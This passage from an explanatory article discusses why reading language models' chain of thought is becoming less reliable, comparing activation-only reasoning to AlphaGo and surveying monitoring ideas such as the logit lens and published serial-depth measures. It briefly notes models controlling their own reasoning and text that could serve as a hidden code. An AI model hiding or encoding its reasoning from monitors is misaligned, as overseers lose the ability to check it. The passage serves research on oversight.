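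Pachocki gives other reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading the chain of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and better training on text has made them much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

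AlphaGo Zero's network played almost as well in a single pass as the 2016 AlphaGo did with a full search, but it left no search record. Similarly, if a language model can answer in one pass a question that once took a page of reasoning, there is no longer a page to read, even if nobody has changed the architecture or trained the model to write less.

### How close would neuralese come to AlphaGo?

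A language model that reasoned entirely in activations would resemble AlphaGo's value network, because it would do a long computation and give only the result in a form people can read. In one respect it would be harder to follow than the whole AlphaGo system, because AlphaGo's search leaves a list of the positions it examined.

Such a model might still be readable. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plans of the Sokoban network, which also reasons in activations. But those plans are routes on a small board, and a language model's reasoning about a legal contract doesn't correspond to positions on a board.

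Brown-Cohen and colleagues also mention applying the logit lens to the activations that the model feeds back, to see which token each would produce. Looped models may suit this technique, because some of them train with a varying number of loops and have to be ready to produce a token after each one. In an informal test on the looped model Ouro-2.6B, the token was the same after every loop in more than 95% of cases, so a monitor could concentrate on the few cases where it changed. But these tokens, like the early move maps in Leela Zero, show the network's best guess at each stage without showing why it changes.

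Translating the activations into sentences might recover more, if researchers could check the sentences. Under Redwood's rule, a developer couldn't make a model that reasons without words count as readable by training it to pass its activations along encoded as text, because the words could then be a code unrelated to their usual meaning. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish their models' opaque serial depth, along with direct tests of how well people can monitor the reasoning.
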